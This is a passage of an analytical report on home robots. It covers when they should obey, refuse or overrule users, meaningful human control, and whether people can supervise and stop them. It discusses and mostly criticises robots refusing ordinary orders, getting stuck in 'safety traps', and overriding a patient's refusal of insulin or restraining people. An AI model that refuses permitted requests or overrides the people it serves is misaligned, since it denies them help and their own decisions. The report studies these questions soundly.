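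Milli's team prove that if a robot has a correct model of its user and makes the best use of what it has learned, it never does worse on average than a robot that follows every order. Always obeying is the best policy only if the user never makes a mistake. For example, a user who has asked for decaf on forty evenings and says "coffee" on the forty-first probably means decaf.

The less reliable the person, the more such a robot can eventually gain by departing from her orders, though it also takes longer to learn what she wants. As it learns, it obeys less, until it follows an order only when it would have chosen the same action anyway. This is a problem for the off-switch argument, because a robot that defers out of uncertainty will gradually lose its reason to defer as it learns.

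The case for disobedience is much weaker if the robot's model of the person is wrong. Milli and colleagues simulated a person whose choices depended on ten features. When the robot's model left some out, the robot disobeyed more than it should have and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. When the model included irrelevant features, the robot obeyed more than necessary but still did better than one that always obeyed.

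A robot's model of its owner might include tidiness, cost and time, but not sentimental value. Suppose the owner tells it to keep a chipped mug that is worth no money and in the way. No weighting of tidiness, cost and time would justify this order, so the robot treats it as a mistake and throws the mug out, and it would be just as confident about throwing out the next keepsake.

Milli and colleagues also propose a test for missing features, which are things a person cares about that the robot's model of her preferences leaves out. The robot obeys her first ten orders regardless, and checks whether it would have followed each one if it had never received any others. A robot that estimates her preferences by finding those that make her order most likely should nearly always agree with a single order. Frequent disagreement suggests the model is missing a feature, and the robot then keeps obeying.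 In the simulations, this improved results when features were missing and did no harm otherwise.

They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience for now. This seems right for orders that affect only the person who gives them, since any model of what someone cares about at home will leave things out. The safety tests described earlier also suggest that current AI models can't be trusted to object only when they should.

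But the argument assumes that the robot and the person share a goal and that nobody else is involved. It is little help when someone orders the robot to read a flatmate's letters, since that may be exactly what the person wants.

### Saying no

Robots need to turn down some orders for quite ordinary reasons. Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, list five questions that a robot should answer before it accepts a command:

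1. Does it know how to do this?
2. Is it physically able to?
3. Can it do it right now, given its other goals?
4. Does its social role oblige it to do this for this person?
5. Would doing it violate a rule or principle?

The first three are uncontroversial. For example, a robot with a broken arm has to decline to lift things. People are more likely to disagree about roles and rules. In Briggs and Scheutz's system, the robot adopts a goal if its role obliges it to and no rule permits it to decline. One rule lets it decline anything that might harm someone, including the robot itself. A supervisor can give ordinary orders, but only an administrator can give certain others. At home, someone would have to choose the administrator, and an older man and his worried children might each want the job.

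In a demonstration of the system, a small Nao robot stood at the edge of a surface. When a person told it to walk forward, its sonar detected no surface ahead, so it refused and gave that as its reason. When the person repeated the order, the robot replied that walking forward was unsafe. The person then promised to catch it and gave the order again, and the robot walked forward.

The exchange shows why a refusal should come with a reason. The person learned what the problem was and could do something about it. Slavkovik and colleagues argue that a machine's ability to refuse is meaningless unless it can give considered reasons. They also accept that machines will sometimes be wrong, so people should be able to override some, but not all, refusals.

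But the robot was easy to persuade with a promise to catch it. Briggs and Scheutz describe no check that the person was close enough to do so, and a four-year-old could make the same promise. The demonstration is a proof of concept with handwritten explanations, so it doesn't show how often such a system would refuse instructions it should follow.

Roles can also make a robot too quick to refuse. In another example from the 2021 paper, a care-home resident asks a robot to come to her room because she needs help, and it follows her although it was supposed to stay in the common area. Briggs and colleagues count this as a mistake. That seems hasty, because she may have dropped her remote control or found her roommate on the floor. The robot should at least ask what is wrong or alert the staff.

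People take a robot's objections seriously. Briggs and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants told a Nao robot to knock down towers of soda cans, including a red one it had just finished building. The robot protested about the red tower, eventually with displays of distress, and gave in after three repeated requests. Roughly a third to a half of participants ended the task before that point. This is encouraging if a robot has a good reason to object. But only some cans were at stake, so the result also suggests that a robot could talk people out of reasonable orders.

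### Intelligent disobedience

A guide dog will refuse to cross a road when a car is coming, even if its handler tells it to go. Trainers call this intelligent disobedience, and Mirsky (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* that robots should learn to do the same. One of her examples is a robot vacuum cleaner that refuses to continue because a small animal is in its path.

Intelligent disobedience also applies when an order is safe in itself but part of an unsafe plan. A guide robot may recognise that the next turn is safe but the route leads to a crossing its user can't manage. It can then suggest another route before they reach the crossing, instead of stopping at the kerb.

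Mirsky developed a five-step procedure for deciding this with Peter Stone. Paster, Rogers and colleagues (2023), in *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023*, apply it to Mohammed, an imaginary care-home resident with breathing problems and depression. He wants to relax and asks the robot to fetch his bag from another room. The bag may contain cigarettes, and the home doesn't allow smoking.

1. Global objectives: the robot has standing goals, in this case Mohammed's physical and mental health.
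2. Local objectives: it works out what he wants now, which is to relax.
3. Plan recognition: it infers how he intends to do it. It offers him chewing gum, and when he insists on the bag, it concludes that he wants to smoke.
4. Consistency check: it finds that this plan conflicts with his health.
5. Mediation: it declines to fetch the bag and suggests meditation, gum or a talk with a nurse.

In the third step, Mohammed's insistence on the bag is poor evidence that he wants a cigarette, because he would also turn down the gum and insist on the bag if he wanted his phone. Paster and colleagues acknowledge that the bag might hold a phone, and that Mohammed may not share the robot's health goal and might prefer to smoke. Even if he does want a cigarette, the ban is only on smoking, so the robot could bring the bag and remind him of the rule.

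The guide dog's refusal is much easier to justify, because the handler doesn't know about the car and would withdraw the order if he did. Mohammed probably already knows that smoking is bad for his lungs. A useful test is whether the person would change the order if they knew what the robot knows. The owner of the vacuum cleaner probably would if she knew about the cat. The test doesn't support another of Mirsky's examples, a grammar checker that corrects a legal document after the user has dismissed the correction.

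Refusals work best when the correct action is clear. *Rebellion and Disobedience as Useful Tools in Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2022) describes a real handheld robot that helps a person lay coloured tiles in a pattern. When the pattern needs no more black tiles, the robot refuses to pick one up and points to the red stack. A robot has no comparable standard for judging how Mohammed should spend his evening.

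A robot can have a good reason for each refusal and still be useless. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig, 2026) models a human leader and an assistant who knows about dangers the leader can't see. One possible outcome is a "safety trap", in which the assistant keeps avoiding harm but never reaches the person's goal. For example, a robot asked to take soup upstairs for someone's lunch might refuse to carry it past the dog, then past the rug, and never deliver it.

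Mirsky suggests that researchers begin with settings where the robot and the person fully share a goal, define clearly what the robot may do alone, and leave ultimate control with the robot's human designers. Leaving control with the designers is a poor fit for a home, because they work for the robot's maker, and the person living with the robot may have different interests.

### When someone refuses medication

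Suppose a woman understands her situation and declines a dose of medication that her health depends on. The robot could accept her decision, keep reminding her, call someone, or give her the dose anyway.

Townsend, Parnell and colleagues (2025), in *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*, use a similar case to show how people can turn social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms (SLEEC, for short) into rules for a robot. People make the moral choice in advance, and the robot only carries it out. The process runs roughly as follows:

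1. The designers map the decision, including what triggers it, what the robot knows and which goals conflict.
2. Doctors, carers, patients and others decide which goal should win in which circumstances.
3. They write each decision as a rule of the form "when A then B unless C". The "unless" part is called a defeater.
4. Engineers translate the rules into a formal language that refers to things the robot can look up, such as whether a medicine is critical and how urgent it is.

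These are the resulting rules for a user who refuses a dose.

| Medication | Default | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Critical, such as insulin | Give it and call support immediately | If it is less urgent, stand off for two hours before giving it and calling support |
| Non-critical, such as vitamins | Don't give it, and count the refusal | After ten refusals in a row, call support and restart the count |

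A patient's daughter can read rules in this format and object to one, which she can't do with the weights of a neural network. New exceptions are also easy to add, although Townsend and colleagues warn that nobody can be sure of having found them all.

Translating a written rule into a formal one can also change its meaning in ways that matter to someone who has just refused a dose. Under the written rule, the robot waits two hours before giving a critical dose of moderate urgency. The formal rule applies that delay only when urgency is below "medium", so a robot following it would give a medium-urgency dose within a minute. Even when the delay applies, the formal rule only requires the robot to act at some point within two hours, so it could give the dose without waiting.

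#### Should the robot ever overrule her?

The rule for critical medication is paternalistic, since it overrides her decision for her own good. Townsend and colleagues invented the case to illustrate the method and don't claim that the rule is right. They leave consultation with patients and professionals to future work.

The best argument for the rule is that a missed dose can do severe and permanent harm, while a refusal may come from a bad mood that passes by the evening, and she might be grateful tomorrow that the robot gave her the drug. This is a good reason to explain the danger, offer the dose again and suggest calling a nurse, but a much weaker reason to give her the drug against her will.

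A patient's refusal of insulin may give the robot information. She might decline because she has already injected it, or because she hasn't eaten and a dose could make her blood sugar dangerously low. In the off-switch game, asking is valuable because the robot acts on the answer, so a robot that gives the drug whatever she answers loses that value.

Even if she is medically wrong, it is still her body. In many countries, a doctor may not treat a competent adult who refuses, and it would be strange to give a robot more authority than her doctor. A rule that lets the robot overrule her might also lead her to get rid of it and lose the reminders she found useful.

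Townsend and colleagues suggest that people should choose such rules behind a "veil of ignorance", John Rawls's idea of designing a society without knowing one's own place in it. Someone who didn't know whether they would be a clear-headed patient or a badly confused one would presumably want the robot to treat the two differently. The rules in the table can't make that distinction because they don't take the user's mental capacity into account.

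#### Impaired capacity

Accepting every refusal isn't satisfactory either. A man with dementia who refuses his heart tablets because he believes they are poison doesn't understand what he is turning down, and leaving him with that belief does little for his autonomy. Mental capacity can also vary with the time of day and the decision, so he may be able to choose his lunch but not to weigh the risk of missing a dose.

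A robot is unlikely to judge this well from his face and voice. It also mustn't treat his refusal as proof that he lacks capacity, or nobody could ever refuse. It is safer for the robot to contact a person with the authority to decide, and calmly keep offering the tablets until that person responds.

People can also make some of these decisions in advance, while they are well enough. A woman in the early stages of dementia might agree that the robot should tell her sister if she refuses two critical doses in a row. It is unclear what the robot should do if she later tells it not to. If she is confused by then, a human will have to decide which of her wishes counts.

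Calling someone also has a drawback, because it reveals what she has refused. This seems acceptable for someone who may not understand the danger, but hard to justify for a competent person who has skipped her vitamins ten times. For critical medication, a better rule might be that when the person refuses, the robot explains the risk, withholds the dose and offers to call someone. If there is already a documented reason to doubt the person's capacity, the robot would instead call the named contact at once.

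### Refusing to help and restraining someone

When a robot refuses to help, the person usually still has the options she would have had without it. If the robot won't bring her whisky, she can fetch it herself or ask a neighbour. Restraining her takes away options she already had, so it needs a much stronger justification.

HRI Value Compass' *Agency*, part of an online guide to values in human-robot interaction, states that a robot should never physically constrain or force its user. It draws on research in which participants rejected physical restraint outright, even when it was meant to help, but accepted repeated medication reminders. People in the kitchen experiments hated repeated demands, but those demands served the robot's own task, whereas a reminder is supposed to benefit the user.

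The difference between refusing and restraining gets smaller when someone depends on the robot. The woman in the poll about the care robot and the drink couldn't fetch things for herself, so a refusal might have left her with no way to get the drink. If a robot has replaced someone's human helper, its refusals can restrict them almost as much as a locked door would. When it refuses, it should at least put them in touch with a person who can decide whether to help.

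A robot can also restrain someone without touching them, for instance by parking in a doorway or putting a walking frame out of reach. Software that prohibits only grabbing and pushing would allow both.

A total ban on robots restraining people may be too strict for small children. Most parents would want a robot to block a toddler's way to the stairs, provided it couldn't tip over onto the child. For adults the ban is a good default, because robots still misjudge danger too often and a struggle with a heavy machine could cause a fall. If a man with dementia heads for the front door at night, the robot can turn on the lights, call his family and go with him instead of holding him back.

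## What does meaningful human control require of a home robot?

A person or a company chose how much a home robot obeys, asks and refuses, and somebody should be able to answer for that choice when it goes wrong. Meaningful human control is supposed to ensure that somebody can, and to keep the robot responsive to human reasons. It doesn't require anyone to steer the robot.

### Where the idea comes from

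The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* (Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues, 2024) traces it to papers that the British campaign group Article 36 circulated from 2013. A human "in the loop" could have hardly any control, for example if they press a fire button whenever a computer prompts them to. Similarly, someone at home could tap "approve" on their phone without knowing what they are approving.

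Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, add that a person may be able to influence one part of a process but not the part that matters most morally, or may misjudge what the system can do. Criminal law usually requires knowledge, intention and a real opportunity to act otherwise for guilt. Blaming someone who had none of these would be unfair, and a court might well refuse.

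Very little of this literature is about homes. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, picks defence, driving and healthcare as the areas where the work is most advanced. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, lists one application to smart-home systems and several to cars, drones and medicine. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention service robots only in passing, suggesting that a healthcare robot should respond more to a user's distress than a shop robot should. Most conclusions about home robots here are therefore inferences from other settings.

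### Guidance control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from a 1998 theory by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza about when people are responsible for their ordinary actions. Fischer and Ravizza argued that a responsible person needs "guidance control", which has two parts.

The first condition is that whatever produces the person's decisions must respond to reasons. A woman with a severe fear of open spaces may see that someone in the street needs help and still be unable to go out. She is excused because she can't act on the reason she recognises.

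The second is that this decision-making process must be the person's own. Brainwashing fails this test even if the victim reasons well afterwards. By contrast, someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin has made the coin part of how she decides, so she can't blame it for the result.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the theory by treating a robot as part of the process through which people act. The theory doesn't require human decisions to be free of outside causes, so people can hand some of the work to a machine and still be responsible for it. But the person and the robot must together meet adapted versions of the two conditions, called tracking and tracing.

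### Tracking

Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the relevant facts. To say what "respond" means, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which asks what would happen if things were different. For a robot that sorts boxes, the part about facts would look like this:

- If a box held rubbish, the robot would treat it as rubbish.
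- If the same box held keepsakes, the robot wouldn't treat it as rubbish.

A good record isn't enough for meaningful human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without a mistake, but researchers then noticed that it was relying on snow in the background. Similarly, a robot that throws out every water-stained cardboard box could be right thirty times in a row because the first thirty held nothing of value.

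The robot's behaviour should also change if the owner's reasons change, for example because she decides to keep her old magazines after all. A robot can meet one requirement and fail the other. It might recognise a bundle of letters but give it no importance, or have instructions to save all letters but fail to recognise them.

The condition allows some errors, because requiring perfection would rule out every system that works with probabilities. Someone therefore has to decide how reliable the system must be for a given purpose. The threshold should presumably be much higher for throwing things away than for moving them to another shelf.

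### Tracing

Tracing requires at least one person who designs, deploys or uses the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately blame them for those effects.

The idea comes from cases like drunk driving. A driver may be too drunk to control the car when it crashes, but his responsibility traces back to his choice to drink, knowing he would drive. With complex machines, responsibility can also trace back to other people. A pilot should check before take-off that the aircraft's systems will let him do his duty, but he has to rely on engineers and inspectors. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that designers must make such checks reasonably easy for users.

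Tracing requires the same person to understand the machine and feel responsible for its use. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but think its use is the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody is then well placed to prevent a disaster. Tracing is meant to ensure that someone is in that position beforehand, as well as to identify someone to blame afterwards.

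### From immediate intentions to general values

Tracking leaves open what a robot should do when reasons conflict. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio therefore order them by how closely they bear on the system's behaviour. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2024), in *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, list the kinds of reason as intentions, plans, norms and values. For a man who wants a robot to clear his mother's storage area, they might be:

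1. Intention: get this box out of the way.
2. Plan: make room for her new walking frame by the weekend.
3. Norm: don't throw away other people's belongings without asking.
4. Value: her safety, and what her past means to her.

Kozlovski quotes a rule that Mecacci and Santoni de Sio suggest for cars. The system should act on the most immediate reason that doesn't conflict with a more general one. In their example, a woman takes manual control of her self-driving car. The car lets her drive until its sensors detect that she isn't slowing down for an obstruction, then takes over because safety is the more general reason.

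The rule works quite well for the storage area. Throwing the box out conflicts with the norm about other people's belongings, so the robot drops that intention and follows the plan, perhaps by moving the box to a different shelf.

The rule works badly when someone makes an unusual choice about her own life. If the mother wants to burn her own letters and the robot counts preserving family memories as a general value, the rule requires it to stop her. The rule could also justify giving insulin to a competent woman who has refused it. Adding personal autonomy to the list of values would help, but the robot would then face two conflicting values at the same level, and the scale ranks reasons by how general they are, not by how much they matter. Even a good rule might have little effect on current robots, because the small models tested with RobotValues mostly failed to follow priorities that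 went against their defaults.

### A box of keepsakes

An invented case shows how the two conditions apply at home. A man buys a robot for his mother, who is 78 and lives alone. An installer sets it up and leaves on a setting that lets it throw things away without asking. While at work one afternoon, the son tells it through an app to clear the junk from her storage area. The robot gets stuck in the doorway with a water-stained box. One of the maker's remote operators connects, steers it through the door to the bin, and drops the box in. The box contains letters from the mother's late sister, and the bin lorry takes it away before she notices.

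#### Whose reasons should it have tracked?

The son had a decent reason for his order, since his mother needed the space. But the letters were hers, and her wish to keep them should have decided what happened to them. Other relatives, such as a granddaughter who hoped to read the letters one day, may have had a weaker claim. The installer and the operator had no stake in the box. The maker's safety rules were among the relevant reasons, but its interest in finishing the job quickly wasn't.

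The robot followed the son's instruction as its software interpreted it. It would have done the same if the box had been full of old newspapers, so it wasn't tracking the contents. It would also have done the same whether or not the mother cared about the letters, because the process gave her wishes no influence.

The definition of tracking doesn't by itself put the mother's reasons first. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only that the reasons be human and relevant, and they accept that people may disagree about which reasons are relevant. They also say that a system can be under meaningful human control while it pursues bad goals, as when a commander knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack.

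Suppose the son had known about the letters and wanted them gone. The robot would have carried out his wishes exactly, and he would have understood what he was doing. By analogy with the commander, this might count as meaningful human control, even though she would be the one who lost the letters. Control by some human is therefore not enough for someone who lives with a robot that other people can instruct. Her own reasons also need to count, and deciding whose reasons should count takes a separate moral argument.

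#### Who understood enough?

| Person | What they understood about the robot | What they thought they had to answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Mother | Didn't know it was clearing anything that day | Nothing, since she had decided nothing |
| Son | Believed it would recognise personal belongings | The order he gave |
| Installer | Knew that it could throw things away without asking | The set-up, which was finished |
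| Remote operator | Knew how it moved and what it could carry | Getting it through the door and to the bin |
| Maker's engineers | Knew that it couldn't tell keepsakes from rubbish | The software, on the assumption that owners check boxes first |

Nobody in the table met both requirements for tracing. The engineers met one and the son met the other, almost exactly as with the programmers and the commanders.

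One could object that the engineers were at least "in a position to understand" that people would blame them. They knew about the weakness, and it isn't hard to predict that such a robot will eventually throw out something precious. On that reading, tracing succeeds and the maker is responsible. The son might also have been in a position to understand the robot if its manual explained the problem.

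How strict the condition is therefore depends on how we read "in a position to". If a warning on page 60 of a manual is enough, almost any product will meet it. A stricter reading seems closer to the purpose, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want someone who is able and motivated to prevent the harm. A son who has never seen the warning doesn't fit that description. The maker could change this by having the robot show him, during set-up, some things it wrongly takes for rubbish.

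### Control without a hand on the controller

Suppose instead that the mother gives the order herself. She first tries the robot on a few boxes and finds it can't tell letters from waste paper. So she puts the boxes she cares about on a shelf it can't reach, tells it to leave everything else by the door until she has looked through it, and goes out to lunch. Both conditions seem to hold even though nobody directs the robot for the next two hours, because it acts on her reasons within limits she understands, and she knows she is answerable for the result.

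In the original case, a trained person was steering the robot at the decisive moment and could have stopped at any time. He didn't know whose box it was or what was in it, and he thought the doorway was his only problem. He had causal control over the box but lacked the knowledge that would have made that control meaningful.

The high shelf helps the mother as much as better software would. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly suggest separate lanes for self-driving cars that can't deal safely with cyclists. Changing the surroundings lets a fairly limited machine stay under control because it no longer meets the situations it would get wrong.

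The same disagreement about timing exists for weapons. Some authors want a human decision shortly before each attack, while Roorda argues that careful planning under NATO's procedures can be enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that people can exercise control in advance, but they doubt that following a procedure gives a commander a sufficient understanding of the weapon. In a home, the equivalent procedure would be accepting the terms of use. By tapping "I agree", the son may formally accept responsibility, but he doesn't learn what the robot does with wet boxes.

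More human intervention isn't always better. Abbink and colleagues warn against overrating human control and point out that a self-driving car can't drive drunk. A home robot that overrides a parent's steering to brake for a toddler still acts on a reason the parent would endorse.

### Four properties to design for

Tracking and tracing are abstract, and in 2023 Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues proposed four properties that are more practical for teams of humans and AI systems. Verhagen and colleagues summarise them roughly as follows, though the household examples are this report's own.

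1. The system has an explicit "moral operational design domain", meaning the situations it may work in and the norms and values it must respect there. Designers build in concrete limits, and people know that it is up to them to decide when the system goes outside them. A robot might be allowed to throw away food packaging but never photographs.
2. People and the system have compatible pictures of each other, including who does what and what each is able to do. The son wouldn't believe that the robot recognises keepsakes, and the robot's software would have a record of whose storage area it was.
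3. The relevant people have both the ability and the authority to control the system, so they can change its goals and correct its behaviour.
4. The system's actions are linked to the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility. Before emptying a box, the robot might tell the son that he is about to approve the disposal of his mother's things.

The first property covers more than the technical operating conditions that safety engineers define, such as "one floor, no stairs". It can also limit what the system may judge. Kozlovski suggests that a self-driving car's domain could keep it off lawns except in emergencies and bar it from assessing the passenger's choice of destination. A home robot could likewise be barred from throwing out photographs and from judging whether its owner has too many.

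The third property is probably the hardest to achieve in a shared home, where ability and authority easily end up with different people. The mother had authority over her letters but no access to the app, while the operator could move the box anywhere but had no right to decide what happened to it. This will often happen when a maker gives full control to whoever creates the account.

### What firefighters' robots and hospitals add

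#### Measuring control

According to Verhagen and colleagues, most of the four properties are still hard to measure. They presented five experts with six deliberately provocative statements about measurement in an online discussion that lasted about 90 minutes. The experts considered a firefighting robot that makes routine decisions itself and hands morally sensitive ones to a human, who can also step in at any time.

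The main danger in this arrangement is that the robot takes a sensitive situation for a routine one. If the human steps in, that is a hit, and if not, it is a miss. Stepping in when the situation really was routine is a false alarm. This gives two measures:

hit rate = hits / (hits + misses)

true discovery rate = hits / (hits + false alarms)

Suppose a home robot mistakes ten keepsakes for rubbish. Its owner saves six of them, and also stops it from throwing out twelve things that really are rubbish. Her hit rate is 60% (6 of the robot's 10 mistakes), and her true discovery rate is 33% (6 of her 18 interventions). Two of the experts thought that only the hit rate mattered for meaningful human control. That seems right for control, since her needless interventions lost nothing and her four misses can't be undone. But if she has to watch every object to get a high hit rate, having the robot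 clear the storage area saves her little effort.

All five experts agreed that when an overloaded operator misses problems, it shows a lack of meaningful control. They also thought the reason for a miss matters. If the operator had no way to notice the problem, the designer may be at fault. Some pointed out that one good or bad outcome proves little, because a person fully in control can still make a mistake. At least two wanted to treat meaningful human control as a matter of degree.

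To measure tracing, most of the experts favoured an existing method called the cascade approach. It scores a person on several aspects in turn, and a low score on one caps everything after it. In the version that Verhagen and colleagues propose, the calculation comes down to

tracing score = min(C, I, U, A, R)

where C is the human's or the robot's level of operational control, whichever is higher, I is the person's involvement, U is how well they understand the robot, A is their ability to interact with it, and R is their understanding of their own responsibility. With made-up scores from 0 to 5, the keepsakes case might look like this.

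| Person | C | I | U | A | R | Tracing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Son | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Remote operator | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Maker's engineers | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

All three get the same final score for different reasons, so the experts also wanted to see the separate scores. The operator would mainly need a clearer idea of his responsibility, perhaps through a rule that he must ask before he puts anything in a bin. The son would need to learn what the robot can't recognise and to have a way to follow what it is doing.

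This study offers ideas more than evidence. It involved one group of five specialists, who had all published on the subject, and nobody operated a robot. Firefighters also have training and a clear role, which most people at home don't.

#### Who checks?

*Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?* (Hille, Hummel and Braun, 2023) reviewed 42 health publications from 2016 to 2021 that used the term "meaningful human control". Only eight mentioned tracking or tracing, and 28 discussed meaningful human control in no more than a paragraph or two. Twenty-five passages named clinicians as the people in control, and only five named patients. A similar pattern with home robots would give control to carers and installers and leave out the person who lives there.

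Hille and colleagues propose dividing the work into enabling control, exercising it and evaluating whether it was there. Evaluation seems the most useful addition for homes. The reviewed texts hardly ever specified who should evaluate control, but hospitals have established procedures and liability rules to build on. In a home, after the letters are gone, nobody has the job of finding out whether the app, the installer or the operator was at fault, and the maker holds most of the records.

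### Which kind of reasons should a robot track?

The philosopher Veluwenkamp objects that the account is unclear about what a "reason" is. A motivating reason is the one a person acts on, while a normative reason is a fact that counts for or against an action. The son's motivating reason for discarding the box was his belief that it held junk. But the box held his aunt's letters, which was a normative reason to keep it even though he didn't know they were there. A robot that tracks what motivates people will copy their mistakes, so Veluwenkamp argues that systems should track normative reasons.

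Verhagen and colleagues summarise a difficulty this creates for responsibility. If the letters are irreplaceable, that is equally a reason for the son, the operator and the engineers to keep them. Learning that the robot ignored this reason therefore doesn't show which of them should answer for it. Veluwenkamp proposes using tracing alone to determine who is responsible.

Kozlovski replies that ignoring people's actual motives can also go wrong. He imagines a gambling addict who tells his self-driving car to take him to a casino, where he will gamble away his child's college fund. The man has excellent reasons not to go, but it is doubtful that the car should refuse to take him. A home robot that tracked only good reasons might refuse to throw out a woman's wedding photographs after her divorce, because she might regret it.

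The reply isn't decisive, because the photographs are hers and she has made up her mind, which is itself a good reason to do as she asks. Someone who accepts Veluwenkamp's view can count respect for personal autonomy among the normative reasons. The robot would then need to judge how much weight autonomy deserves, and current models would probably do that badly. Veluwenkamp's separate roles for tracking and tracing still seem sensible for a home robot. Tracking would describe how the robot ought to behave, and tracing would identify who is responsible for its behaviour.

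### When reasons don't settle the matter

Kozlovski's own objection is that reasons often don't single out one best action. In an example he takes from Joseph Raz, someone has to choose between becoming a lawyer and becoming a clarinettist. Neither career need be better, but they aren't exactly equal either. If they were, a slightly higher salary for the lawyer would settle the choice, and for most people it wouldn't.

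Such choices are common in homes. Suppose the mother has a box of her sister's letters and a box of her children's drawings, but space for only one of them. A robot could score the letters 0.71 and the drawings 0.69 and discard the drawings, but the reasons for keeping each box can't be compared that precisely. The ordering from intentions to values doesn't help, since the same value supports keeping either box.

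Tracing is also weaker if it relies on the robot's explanations. In another of Kozlovski's examples, a meal planner recommends a banana over a pear because the banana is creamy. Creaminess is a reason to choose the banana, but it doesn't explain why the pear's sweetness counted for less. If the robot tells the son that it kept the letters because they were old, he still can't justify the loss of the drawings to his mother.

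Kozlovski leaves the solution to future research but mentions several possibilities. Designers could make the criterion more precise in advance, for example by telling the robot to keep whatever is oldest. They could have the system detect such cases and pass them to a human, although this might make the system much less useful if the cases are common. Or they could build on the philosopher Ruth Chang's view that when reasons don't settle a choice, a person can create a new reason for one option by committing herself to it.

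The objection seems less damaging for a home robot because most of these choices are minor, like the one between bananas and pears. Any acceptable option will do as long as the robot stays within the limits its owner has set. When a choice is important and permanent, the robot can ask the person whose life it affects. In the off-switch game, asking was valuable because the person knew something the robot didn't. Here the mother may not know which box matters more until she has to choose, but the choice is still hers. If Chang is right, making that choice is part of running her own life, and a robot that chose for her would take that away even if she was content with the result.

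### Does the term mean anything definite?

Critics also complain that people use the term for too many different things. Calvert writes that interpretations have been diverging, and that this has made the idea harder to apply. Abbink and colleagues, including Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, say their handbook doesn't try to settle on one meaning.

Some variation is reasonable, because control over a missile shouldn't look the same as control over a vacuum cleaner. A loose term has also helped lawyers, engineers and philosophers talk to each other. Calvert proposes working out shared principles that each field can then fill in.

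The term could still become just a label. Hille and colleagues worry that people will treat "meaningful human control" as proof that using a system is justified, without asking whether it is. Makers of home robots would have an obvious incentive to use the term this way, because an app with a stop button is cheap and sounds like control. Meeting the tracking and tracing conditions is harder, because a maker would have to say whose wishes can change what the robot does with a box, and who knows enough about its mistakes to step in before the box reaches the bin.

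## Can people supervise and stop a home robot in practice?

A stop button gives a person control only if she can use it before the harm happens. An adult who is awake, in the room and watching the robot can probably stop a slow mistake, such as carrying the wrong box to the bin. She will often be too late to stop a fast mistake, and for much of the day nobody in a home is watching the robot.

To supervise a robot, a person has to notice that something is wrong, understand what the robot is doing, decide to step in, and do so effectively. Ordinary life at home makes each of these steps harder.

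| Person | How supervision is likely to fail |
|---|---|
| Asleep | She notices nothing until a noise wakes her, and then needs time to work out what is going on |
| Out of the house | He may get a message, but he sees only what the camera shows and can't pull anyone out of the way |
| Busy | The cook has her back to the robot and both hands full |
| Young child | The child may see the robot coming without understanding the danger, or may press "stop" for fun |
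| Person with dementia | He may forget what the robot is there to do, or what the button is for |

The experiments below tested people who were awake and paying at least some attention, so supervision probably worked better there than it would in most homes.

### How far a robot moves before it stops

Suppose a robot is moving at 0.5 m/s, and a person who is watching it takes two seconds to see a danger and press a button. The robot travels 1 metre in that time (0.5 × 2). With the gentle braking from the kettle example, it needs another 12.5 centimetres to stop. In general,

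distance = v × t + v²/2a

where t is the time until the stop command reaches the motors, and v²/2a is the braking distance, as before.

Most of the stopping distance is what the robot travels while the person reacts, so better brakes hardly help. If she has to find her phone, unlock it and open an app, she might take ten seconds, and the robot would cover about 5 metres, which is longer than many kitchens. If she reacts in two seconds, the robot would have to move at less than 0.24 m/s for her to stop it within half a metre. That is tediously slow for most jobs, though it might be acceptable near a crawling baby.

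A robot's arms are harder to supervise than its wheels. A hand holding a knife and moving at 0.5 m/s travels 10 centimetres in a fifth of a second, and hardly anyone can react that fast.

### Noticing, understanding and deciding

Two seconds is also optimistic, because people can be slow to react to a robot's mistakes even when they are standing in front of it. Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or 'Noise'*, put a coffee-making robot arm in a university hallway for about three weeks and programmed it to make occasional mistakes, such as leaving out the cup. The 49 people who used it took an average of about 19 seconds to show any visible reaction after a mistake became recognisable. The standard deviation was about 37 seconds, so a few very slow reactions probably pulled the average up.

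These reactions included laughing or commenting to a friend, and nobody was trying to stop the robot. A missing cup is also harmless, and people would presumably react faster to a swinging kettle. But these people were waiting for the robot to make their coffee, while someone at home would often be looking elsewhere.

People notice a robot's problem more easily when it is visible. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) asked 27 staff and PhD students to supervise a simulated robot exploring tunnels. Participants could step in once per tunnel by giving the robot a new destination. The 11 novices relied on clear signs of trouble, such as the robot stalling next to a wall. The more experienced participants waited longer before stepping in because they knew that the robot sometimes freed itself.

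A novice's caution seems right when a robot is carrying hot water, but only inefficient when it is vacuuming. Many dangerous mistakes in a home don't look like stalling, though. A robot taking a grandmother's tablets to her grandson by mistake moves as smoothly as one taking them to her. The participants in the tunnel study also had only one robot to watch and nothing else to do.

### Do people trust robots too much?

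Even a person who sees a robot make a mistake may assume that the robot knows better. Researchers call this overtrust, which means relying on a robot more than its reliability warrants.

#### Letters, orange juice and a laptop

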